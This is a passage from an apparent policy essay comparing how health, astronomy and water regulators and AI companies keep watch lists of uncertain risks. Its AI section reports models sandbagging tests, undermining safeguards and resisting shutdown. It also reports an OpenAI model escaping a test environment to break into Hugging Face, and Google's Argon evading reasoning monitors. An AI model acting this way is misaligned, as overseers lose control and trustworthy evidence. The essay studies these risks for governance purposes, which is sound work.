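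The ratio also can't show how common the harm is, because it leaves out how many people use each product. If Product X has 40 million users and the other products have 100 million between them, both have 0.3 reports of the harm per million users, and the ratio is 6 only because users of Product X complain less about everything else. If Product X has 4 million users, its rate is ten times that of the others. The developer may be the only one who knows the real number, so a regulator that collects reports should also ask for usage figures. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against using such ratios to estimate how often a harm occurs or to infer its cause, since this can lead to unjustified alarm.

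### Hazards with no good measure

Some hazards have no good indicator yet. For example, there is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer, and each step in a gradual loss of human control might look like an ordinary convenience. In such cases the likelihood ratio is a guess, so a probability updated with Bayes' rule will look more precise than it is.

An owner can sometimes measure one step toward the harm. For gradual loss of control, this might be how often people in a particular job overrule an AI system's recommendations. But that number may fall either because people have stopped checking or because the recommendations have improved. The owner could find out which by adding a few recommendations known to be wrong, where they can do no damage, and counting how many of them people catch.

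Another option is to record a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three more. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. The lower figure, called "belief", covers what the evidence supports, and the higher one, "plausibility", covers everything the evidence doesn't rule out. CSET argues that such methods often suit AI risk better than a single probability, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. They are also practical for a watch list, because research that narrows the range from 0–60% to 0–20% is clearly progress, even if it finds no sign of the hazard.

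An owner with nothing else to measure can repeat an expert survey, since both groups in the 2023 project rated a change of mind among their peers as highly informative. This works only if the experts are responding to evidence about the risk, because if they are all influenced by each other, ten experts changing their minds may provide no more evidence than one.

### Test results and ordinary use

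Tests of AI systems are convenient indicators because they produce a number on demand, but the results may not reflect how a system behaves in real use. A test may last an hour when real tasks last weeks, or use different tools and instructions from those customers use. People also find new uses for a system after its release, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

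All of this weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose a safe system would pass a test 98% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time. If the initial estimate is a 2% chance that the system is dangerous, a pass lowers it only to about 1.8%, while a failure raises it to about 9%. More passes may add little, because whatever let a dangerous system pass the first time will probably do so again.

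The owner can check how well a test reflects ordinary use by measuring the same behaviour in both, with suitable protection for users' privacy. If an assistant gives bad medical advice in 1% of test conversations and 4% of a sample of real ones, the test understates the problem, and the owner should give its results less weight until someone finds out why.

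## Moving a risk up, down or off the list

A watch list needs rules for moving a risk up to a tier with more duties, down to a tier with fewer, or off the list. Without them, the health ministry could record bigger and bigger jumps in medicine orders for years and still leave its entry on purchasing agents where it was.

### The rules

The ministry's entry already has a trigger for an early review if orders for a medicine double within a week of a small delay. A trigger for promotion must also include the duty that follows. The ministry might decide that if orders double in this way twice in a year, wholesalers must limit the size of any order that no person has approved. It should also decide in advance what to do about an unclear result, because unclear results caused problems for Anthropic's policy.

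The threshold for demoting a hazard should be a lower probability than the threshold for promoting it, or a hazard near the line will keep moving between tiers. Suppose the ministry's costs match those in the earlier worked example, where watching stopped being the cheapest option above a probability of about 14%. The ministry promotes a hazard at 14%, and its estimates vary around the right figure with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the right figure is exactly 14%, each new estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. With four reviews a year and a single threshold, the hazard would change tier about twice a year, and hospitals would keep adopting and abandoning the same safeguards. If the ministry demotes only below 7%, it would mistakenly demote the hazard about once in 25 years.

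The gap delays the removal of safeguards. Watching is the cheapest option again at 10%, but a hazard that had fallen to that level would keep its safeguards for another 19 months on average, until an estimate happened to come in below 7%. More accurate estimates would allow a narrower gap.

Each entry also needs a date by which somebody must promote the hazard, drop it, or renew the entry and say what evidence is missing and who is collecting it. If nobody decides by then, the least bad default is probably to pass the decision to somebody more senior, such as the minister. If the entry lapsed instead, people who want the hazard off the list would only have to stall. If promotion were automatic, people who want the safeguards would have no reason to help with the research. If the entry simply stayed, the deadline would have no effect.

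Some hazards are too urgent to wait for the next scheduled review, so an emergency route lets one person promote a hazard within a day or two on incomplete evidence. The promotion should end after, say, 60 days unless the usual process confirms it, because otherwise emergency promotions will tend to become permanent.

In ordinary cases, a named person other than the hazard's owner should decide, because the owner may have spent years on it and be reluctant to let it go. Whoever decides should publish the reason and the evidence that would change the decision, so the next reviewer can tell whether anything new has come up.

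Five lists in medicine, astronomy and water safety follow some of these rules and ignore others, and their results differ enormously.

### Coronavirus variants

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts notable variants of the coronavirus into three tiers. In 2021, a "variant under monitoring" had genetic changes that might matter. A "variant of interest" had changes likely to affect how the virus behaves, and was spreading in several countries. A "variant of concern" spread more easily, caused worse disease, or made vaccines, treatments or tests less effective, on a scale that mattered worldwide. WHO (2021) kept the bar for a variant of interest "relatively low" so that surveillance would miss little.

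South Africa reported a new variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, and WHO put it under monitoring the same day. Two days later, after its advisory group on virus evolution met, WHO named the variant Omicron and made it a variant of concern, skipping the middle tier.

The group had little evidence, and the earliest known sample was 17 days old. The group knew that Omicron had many mutations, that early signs suggested it could reinfect people who had already had Covid-19, and that cases were rising in almost every South African province. Nobody knew whether it caused worse disease. But Omicron did spread as the group feared, and WHO later found that Omicron's descendants made up over 98% of the virus sequences laboratories had published since February 2022.

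WHO could move this fast partly because the experts were already in place. A working group had tracked variants since June 2020 and became the formal advisory group in November 2021, the month it had to assess Omicron (Perkins, Van Kerkhove and colleagues, 2022).

The duties that came with the top tier were also fairly light. WHO (2021) asked countries to report their first cases, and asked those with the capacity to study the variant's severity and its effect on vaccines and tests. A false alarm would have wasted some laboratory time. But many governments went further than WHO asked and banned flights from southern Africa, some before WHO had made its decision, so the duties attached to the label were only part of the disruption the alarm caused.

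The process is slower without an emergency. According to WHO's dashboard, the first known sample of a later variant, XFG, dates from 27 January 2025. WHO put the variant under monitoring on 25 June.

WHO is also slow to demote a COVID-19 variant, because it wants firm evidence that the variant no longer adds much risk. Alpha remained a variant of concern until March 2022, although Delta had almost completely displaced it by autumn 2021.

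By 2023 the tiers had stopped being useful, because nearly every new variant descended from Omicron and so counted as a variant of concern. That March, WHO began to classify Omicron's descendants separately and reserved the top tier for major changes in the virus that require a major public health response. Any list can develop this problem if moving an item up is much easier than moving it down.

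### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers rate asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could devastate a local area. A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026). A month later its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. NASA's *Lessons Learned 2024 YR4* (2025) describes it as the most potentially hazardous object the field had seen in 20 years. It was probably more than 50 metres across, several times the size of the meteor that injured over 1,500 people around Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

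Passing 1% set off notifications that the agencies had agreed on long before. NASA's planetary defence office informed the rest of NASA and other US agencies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, informed the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, where space agencies work out how they might deflect an asteroid. The European Space Agency (ESA) explained at the time that if the chance stayed above 1%, the advisory group would advise the UN and might begin to compare possible spacecraft missions. Planning for emergency measures on the ground starts at 10%.

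The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked on 18 February 2025, at 3.1% by NASA's calculation and 2.8% by ESA's. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. By 24 February it was 0.004%, and IAWN ended its notifications about the asteroid with *Final Notification* (2025).

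This rise and collapse is normal. If the places where the asteroid might be on the day it could hit form a strip 100 Earths long, with the Earth somewhere inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations might shorten the strip to 33 Earths, and if the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. Eventually the strip gets so short that the Earth either falls outside it, which makes a hit almost impossible, or fills it, which makes a hit almost certain. If the estimates are accurate, 99 out of 100 asteroids that reach 1% will miss, and as many as a third will pass 3% first.

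In its *Potential Impact Notification*, IAWN warned people at the start that the chance of impact could climb to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1%. It also said the asteroid would be too faint to observe from early April 2025 until June 2028. Astronomers therefore had a deadline and good reason to book the big telescopes quickly.

IAWN was slightly stricter about ending the alert than about issuing it. The chance of an Earth impact dropped below 1% on 21 February, but the network kept checking for a few more days to confirm the drop, according to a UN statement that Gondola reposted. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid after that because it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. New observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out in early 2026.

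This false alarm cost little. The thresholds required people to send messages and make observations, and the estimated risk collapsed before anyone had to pay for a spacecraft.

### Drug-safety signals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year of side effects and other problems. It searches them for signals that a drug may be doing harm, using methods such as the reporting ratio described earlier. Since 2007 the law has required it to publish potential signals every quarter. It lists each one as under evaluation until it decides whether to act.

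Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed up 603 signals that the FDA had published from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 68.5% of them. It took regulatory action on 78% of the resolved signals, usually by changing the drug's label, and decided not to act on the rest. The remaining 190 or so signals were still open, though even the newest were about two years old. The law requires the FDA to publish a signal by a set date but sets no deadline for resolving it.

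The 78% figure doesn't mean that 78% of alarms are real, because FDA staff screen the signals before publication, and adding a warning to a label is easy enough that it may be worth doing on weak evidence. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for outside research on the signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant studies for 57 resolved signals, and those studies supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. Either the FDA had good evidence that it didn't publish, or it acted on little evidence. Outsiders can't tell which, a serious gap in a system that otherwise publishes so much. *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety*, an editorial published with the study, called for far more openness.

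### Europe's surface-water watch list

Unlike the previous three systems, the European Union's watch list for rivers, lakes and coastal waters has a time limit for every entry. *Article 8b Watch list*, part of the EU's directive on water quality standards, requires the European Commission to update the list every two years and limits continuous monitoring of any substance to four years. The Commission must remove a substance sooner if it has enough data to assess the risk. If the risk turns out to be widespread, the substance becomes a candidate for a second list with binding standards. Countries would then have to agree on a maximum concentration and try to cut the pollution at its source, as *New substances added to the EU's surface water watchlist* explains.

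Substances do leave the list. The first list, in 2015, had ten substances or groups. The European Commission added three in 2018 and six in 2020, and by 2025 all 19 had reached the end of their monitoring. Updates ran late, with four in ten years instead of five, so some entries formally stayed on the list for more than four years.

But leaving the list is not the same as a decision. Half of the first ten entries did move towards binding standards:

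- the contraceptive ingredient ethinylestradiol
- the natural hormones estradiol and estrone
- the painkiller diclofenac
- three macrolide antibiotics
- five neonicotinoid insecticides

The European Commission proposed standards for them in October 2022 as part of a larger package. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the package in September 2025, ten years after the first list.

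The watch list delayed binding standards for three of these substances: diclofenac, estradiol and ethinylestradiol. The Commission had already proposed the standards in 2012, but some governments objected, partly because of the cost of treating waste water, and the compromise was to monitor the substances instead. Monitoring then ended at the four-year limit, and no one was required to decide what to do about the results.

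### America's drinking-water candidates

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the slowest of the five systems. Under a 1996 law, it must publish a Contaminant Candidate List of unregulated substances and microbes every five years, and decide whether to regulate at least five of them. Listing imposes no duties on water suppliers. To regulate a contaminant, the head of the agency must find that it may harm health, that it occurs in public water often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and that regulation offers a meaningful chance to reduce the risk. The law leaves the third finding to the agency head's "sole judgment". The EPA has no deadline for deciding whether to regulate any particular contaminant, but once it decides to regulate one, it has two years to propose a limit and normally another 18 months to finalise it.

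In the latest round, the EPA started with 81 entries. It found that 35 might have enough data to evaluate, assessed 14 of those against the three tests, and reached decisions on nine. It decided not to regulate any of the nine, according to its *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026).

The *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, counts 209 different chemicals or chemical groups across the six lists since 1998, including the current draft. Only two, PFOA and PFOS, have received enforceable limits. Both belong to the PFAS family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as non-stick cookware and firefighting foam. The EPA listed them in 2009, had water suppliers test for them from 2013 to 2015, decided to regulate them in 2021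 and set limits in 2024. Suppliers have until 2029 to comply, and in May 2026 the EPA proposed to extend the deadline to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* (2026).

PEER, which wants more regulation, uses the stricter count. It excludes three other PFAS for which the 2024 rule set individual limits, because the EPA had never listed them by name. The EPA now proposes to withdraw those three limits.

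Many entries on a good watch list will turn out not to matter, so two out of 209 isn't damning by itself. The EPA has made final decisions on 41 chemicals and chose not to regulate 38 of them. The latest nine decisions look sensible, because none of those contaminants exceeded the EPA's health benchmark in more than 0.2% of the water systems tested. The bigger problem is the 168 or so entries without a final decision. By PEER's count, 51 chemicals have appeared on at least three lists, and three have appeared on all six.

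The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Safe Drinking Water Act* (2011) that the EPA chose contaminants for a decision because data were available, and did not rank them by danger to the public. The first 20 decisions were all negative, and in 16 of them the EPA's reason was that the contaminant hardly occurred in public water. One official called such cases the "low hanging fruit". Of the 60 contaminants on the first two lists, 40 had no decision, and 17 had been on all three lists published by then but still lacked the data needed for one.

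Poor coordination made the shortage of data worse. The EPA needs evidence of how common a contaminant is and how harmful it is to make a decision, but different offices collected each kind. For example, the water office was testing supplies for the explosive RDX but didn't list RDX when another office asked which health assessments the water office needed. For nine of the first 20 decisions, the EPA relied on tests that could not detect the contaminant at the level where it might do harm. GAO later found that test results also arrived too late for the current round of decisions, so the EPA typically used them in the next round, five years later.

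GAO made 17 recommendations, and the EPA agreed with two. The EPA replied that the candidate list already represented the contaminants of greatest concern, that written criteria weren't practical because cases vary so much, and that guidance could stop it from improving its methods. GAO rightly answered that the variety of cases is a reason to give staff more guidance. EPA (2011) told Congress that the agency was learning from each round and planned to assess contaminants in groups.

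The EPA later adopted much of the advice. GAO has closed many of the recommendations as implemented, including the call for more sensitive tests. In the 2026 round, every test could detect its contaminant at the health benchmark. The EPA never set up a coordinated way to collect the two kinds of data, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented.

Some decisions are still easy. One of the nine contaminants in the 2026 decisions was profenofos, an insecticide that American farmers appear to have stopped using around 2011 and that lost its registration in 2018. An easy "no" counts toward the quota of five decisions as much as a hard "yes" does, so an agency short of data has a strong incentive to pick the easy ones.

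The EPA's hardest decision to regulate has been over perchlorate, an ingredient in rocket fuel that can interfere with the thyroid. The agency listed it in 1998, proposed in 2008 not to regulate it, decided in 2011 to regulate it after all, and withdrew that decision in 2020. In 2023 a federal court ruled that the EPA could not withdraw a decision to regulate. The agency proposed a limit in January 2026 and must finalise it by May 2027, 29 years after the first listing.

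GAO's account of the 2008 proposal shows how little readers can learn from a published reason. The head of the EPA's water office had told staff to prepare a decision not to regulate perchlorate. The EPA's scientists had written that water with a certain level of perchlorate was "likely" to expose infants and children to more than the safe dose, and the White House budget office then changed "likely" to "may". The EPA published a brief summary of the budget office's comments, so readers could not see who had asked for which change.

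The 2023 ruling could also make the EPA more reluctant to regulate. The agency used to assume that it could reverse a decision if later analysis showed little benefit. Now that it can't, it is considering whether to study benefits and treatment methods before it decides. This is reasonable, but it adds work at the stage with no deadline. If a risk can't be moved back down a list, the people deciding will want a lot more evidence before they move it up.

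The EPA has at least improved its rule for dropping contaminants. For the draft of the sixth list, its reviewers recommended 12 chemicals that the agency had earlier decided not to regulate. The agency looked for new evidence that these chemicals were more worrying, found none for nine of them, and left those nine out of *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List 6* (2026). A dropped hazard should be able to return only when someone has learned something new about it.

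### Which features go with decisions

| System | Tiers | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO variants | Under monitoring, of interest, of concern | Regular assessments; urgent meetings within days | Omicron reached the top tier two days after South Africa reported it |
| Asteroid warnings | Torino levels 0 to 10; notification at 1% | How long telescopes can see the asteroid | Alarm over 2024 YR4 closed after about four weeks |
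| US drug signals | Under evaluation, then action or no action | Publication every quarter; no deadline for a decision | 68.5% of 603 resolved; action on 78% of those |
| EU surface water | Watch list, then binding standards | Four years for each substance | All 19 entries from 2015 to 2020 taken off; ten years to a provisional deal on standards |
| US drinking water | Candidate list, decision to regulate, legal limit | At least five decisions every five years | 3 decisions to regulate and 38 not to, with 209 chemicals and groups listed |

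The clearest pattern is that organisations move a risk up the list more readily when the next step is cheap. A notification costs almost nothing, and a new drug label costs little. A limit on a chemical in drinking water can oblige thousands of suppliers to install new equipment, and after the 2023 ruling the EPA can't reverse a decision to set one. An organisation that wants timely decisions should therefore add small steps between watching a risk and requiring full safeguards, as the asteroid agencies do with their thresholds of 1% and 10%.

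Deadlines help only if they require a decision about each contaminant by a set date, and neither law does this. The EPA's deadline applies to the agency as a whole, which can meet it by deciding easy cases while a hard one waits for decades. The EU's applies to each substance, but it only limits how long the substance is monitored and doesn't require a decision.

It also helps if the people deciding can get the evidence they need. Astronomers knew which observations would settle the question about 2024 YR4 and had a few weeks to make them. The EPA needs both occurrence data and health data to decide, and it has often lacked one or the other.

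Naming who decides and publishing the reasons seem to affect speed less. American law names the EPA's decision-maker more plainly than most, and the agency explains its decisions at great length. These rules are still worth having, because GAO could not have criticised the first 20 decisions so precisely if the EPA had not published its reasons.

Five cases can't prove any of this, since they differ in many other ways. An orbit is much easier to work out than the effect of a chemical on infants over many years. A high rate of promotion also isn't always good. In 1986 Congress ordered the EPA to regulate 83 contaminants, with 25 more to follow every three years, and most of today's limits date from that period. Critics complained that the law made the agency regulate substances that posed little risk, and Congress replaced it with the present system in 1996.

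### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The fast systems depend on measurements that everyone accepts. At the peak of the alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4, NASA's and ESA's estimates of the chance of impact differed by 0.3 percentage points. In the 2023 forecasting project, by contrast, the worried group's estimates would have passed a trigger set at a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe long ago, while the sceptical group's would still be below it.

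More observation was also bound to settle the question about the asteroid, because its orbit stayed the same while astronomers studied it. AI hazards change during study as developers release new models, so more data may not narrow the range of estimates.

The slow systems can work, up to a point, for a substance like perchlorate, which is the same now as in 1998. If a regulator had put chatbots on a five-year list when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, its first decisions would not be due until late 2027, and they would cover products that had long since disappeared.

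WHO's system is the closest match because it deals with a hazard that changes within weeks. But WHO could compare Omicron with four earlier variants of concern, using the same kinds of genetic sequences and case counts, which laboratories in many countries shared. There are no earlier cases of a large-scale loss of control to compare with a new warning sign, and AI developers hold much of the relevant evidence themselves. An AI watch list can therefore copy WHO's standing expert group and its first duties, which take little effort, more easily than its definitions.

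All five systems also start from a harm that everyone recognises. An entry on AI welfare doesn't, so a test result alone could not move it up the list.

Many disputed AI hazards look more like microplastics, which are on the EPA's latest draft list. The agency reports that scientists still need to work out which particles are harmful, and that no validated method exists for measuring them in drinking water. Setting a trigger for promotion would be premature for an entry like that, so its time limit should apply to the research instead. If there is still no usable measure after two or three reviews, the decider should have to either fund a better attempt or decide on judgement alone.

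## How AI companies track unsettled risks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards a model needs if it has one of them. All three also face hazards that they can't measure well or that experts dispute. OpenAI has a separate research tier for some of these hazards. Google added a lower tier in 2026, though it is meant for smaller harms. Anthropic has no second tier, but as the danger gets harder to rule out, the company asks for stronger arguments that a model is safe.

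The label "tracked" can mislead. Google uses it for its lower tier, while OpenAI uses it for its top tier, "Tracked Categories". The risks in OpenAI's top tier already have safeguards tied to them, so they are closer to settled risks than to entries on a watch list.

### OpenAI's research tier

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which requires them during development as well. A risk has to meet five criteria to enter this tier:

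1. Plausible: someone can describe a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has tests, or could build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
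5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

The second tier, Research Categories, is for hazards that don't meet these criteria but could still cause severe harm or contribute to it. It has five entries:

| Research Category | The worry | OpenAI's listed response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Write a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
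| Sandbagging | A model behaves differently in tests than in real use, so the results are misleading | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume the model is as capable as it could plausibly be |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | A model copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives its overseers or sabotages the controls on it | For any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, show that the safeguards would still hold |
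| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone to build a weapon | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI puts hazards in this category either because they need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, or because they do no direct harm but could weaken the defences against a Tracked risk. For example, a model that deliberately fails a test of its hacking ability makes the cybersecurity threshold useless.

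For all five, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm would happen, develop better tests, and publish summaries of its findings where it can. Several responses in the table go beyond research. But two of them apply only once a model reaches a threshold in another category, so if OpenAI underestimates a model's hacking skills, it may also skip the checks on the model's autonomy.

OpenAI gives few rules for promoting a hazard out of the research tier. Its response to autonomous replication is to promote that hazard, but it doesn't say what test result would trigger this. The company reviews the research tier "periodically" and the whole framework at least once a year. No entry has its own deadline, so a hazard could stay in the research tier as long as some chemicals have stayed on the EPA's candidate list.

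The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, receives each review and judges whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reject its recommendations and can act without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders have no formal role, although the group may ask for independent opinions.

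### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in looks a lot like an example of long-range autonomy, one of the five research hazards. OpenAI had warned in its framework 15 months earlier that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past test environments or monitoring, and that the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

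OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had the right hazard on its list, but had not set a requirement for it that would have applied in time.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It said most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. It had also found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that finding under the existing framework. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 tiers are still the latest public ones, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will keep the research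 tier.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published rules. A new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing cost, and that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and monitors all internal use of models with tools. These measures guard against long-range autonomy and models that undermine their controls. OpenAI now treats both as settled risks, though its public framework still lists them as subjects for research.

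It is less clear who looks after the research tier. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI disputes this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) includes an update in which a spokesperson said that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

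In both accounts, senior people are in charge of separate subjects, so the dispute is mostly about whether one team still looks at all the risks together. The three subjects the spokesperson listed are the three Tracked Categories. Someone may well be responsible for sandbagging too, but the spokesperson didn't mention anyone.

### Google's tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, two so far, for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. A model reaches the first if it could help people with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on that smaller scale. It reaches the second, for stealth and situational awareness,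 if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

Google also has alert thresholds, which are easy to confuse with tracked levels. It sets an alert threshold slightly below a critical level to catch models that may reach the critical level before their next assessment. Suppose Google scored models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with biological weapons, and judged that significant harm becomes possible at 50 and severe harm at 80. The tracked level would be 50 and the critical level 80. If models typically gained 5 points between assessments, the alert threshold would be 75. If they began gaining 15 points, Google would have to lower the alert threshold to 65, but the tracked level would stay at 50 because a model with that score could still do the same harm.

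Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is sensible after a false alarm, but it also lets Google make the alert less sensitive when it would otherwise have to pay for a response.

Google's tracked levels require it to reduce risks as well as monitor them. When a model reaches one, Google must develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and an internal body must accept that risk before a general release. For stealth, Google repeats the assessment periodically. The assessment also covers risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, and Google must add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. A critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

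The new tier sorts risks by severity, so it has no category for hazards that might be severe but that experts dispute. Google has labeled such hazards "exploratory" instead. Misalignment had this label until April 2026, when Google merged it with the risks of automated AI research and gave it the stealth level, with the duties that follow. Manipulation by AI is still exploratory.

In a review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomed the tracked levels and suggested that other companies consider something similar. But the reviewer found them vague. Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, which is the only difference between its two levels for weapons. It also doesn't say which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars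 in damage is crude, but two people applying it could expect to get the same answer.

Google applied the new levels in October, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to the report's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. Google added safeguards, built a system for monitoring AI agents, and carried out a broader assessment of the risk of losing control.

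The wording of the stealth finding shows why the reviewer's complaint matters. Google can't rule out that Argon is approaching a level at which Google couldn't rule out that the model would undermine human control. These two hedges make it hard to say what evidence would disprove the finding. Still, the level was useful if it led Google to assess and monitor a risk it might otherwise have left for later.

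Google's framework gives monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts as one example of an extra protection against stealth. This safeguard may be weaker than it sounds, because Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, although it then does worse on hard tasks. He also thinks that broad, judgement-based assessments like Google's work only if the people in charge care about safety. So far, he finds all three companies' decisions reasonable.

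### Anthropic's rising standard of proof

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third is for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the fourth is for AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. None is a watch tier. Anthropic leaves other risks to its usage policy and its research on how AI affects society.

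The misalignment threshold is one way to deal with a disputed risk without a separate tier. It applies once AI systems have enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, a developer may need only a simple argument, such as that its models aren't capable of such sabotage. When that argument gets harder to defend, the developer has to add other evidence, such as limits on what the models can access, monitoring of what they do, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people. By the time AI does much of the research behind the risk assessment, the developer should consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

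This avoids a problem with tiers, where a hazard can stay just below a threshold for years while evidence accumulates. But Anthropic presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to meet this one, though it doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every few months. A case from February 2026 suggests how a company can use such reports when a result is unclear. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but said that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every new model clearly more capable than Opus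 4.5.

That is a good rule for borderline cases because people can start the work before they agree about the threshold. A report is also far less of a burden than a pause. However, the approach doesn't cover hazards outside the four thresholds.

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but these differ widely. Anthropic's applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause, or if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies if developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and this continues for several months, or if a model becomes a superhuman researcher. Google's first level requires progress to accelerate "substantially" and gives no figure. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic's threshold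 would be met, OpenAI's might not be, and Google would have to judge whether the acceleration was substantial.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Anthropic plans to improve security, keep complete logs of important AI development work, and publish externally reviewed reports. A company can more easily set a low threshold when crossing it doesn't require halting development.

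A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic defined its threshold as two years of progress in one, and some readers pointed out that this could mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which may bring much less than twice the progress. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. If the effective computing power behind AI grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

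### Manipulation: dropped by one company, added by another

The status of AI manipulation, a disputed risk, has changed several times since 2023. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed "persuasion" as one of four tracked risks. One of OpenAI's tests for it compared its models' arguments with human replies on a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said the risk didn't fit its criteria, which cover only a specific kind of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would continue to study persuasion, ban the use of its products for political manipulation, investigate influence operations and support laws on labelling AI-generated content.

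Oren Etzioni, who had founded a non-profit to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Another researcher told the magazine that it seemed reasonable to handle the problem through OpenAI's terms of use. Both have a point, because OpenAI kept monitoring persuasion but no longer had a threshold at which it would have to hold back a model.

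OpenAI didn't publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion. One might look like this:

| Criterion | Does manipulation meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. A model could talk many people out of a vaccine during an epidemic, for example |
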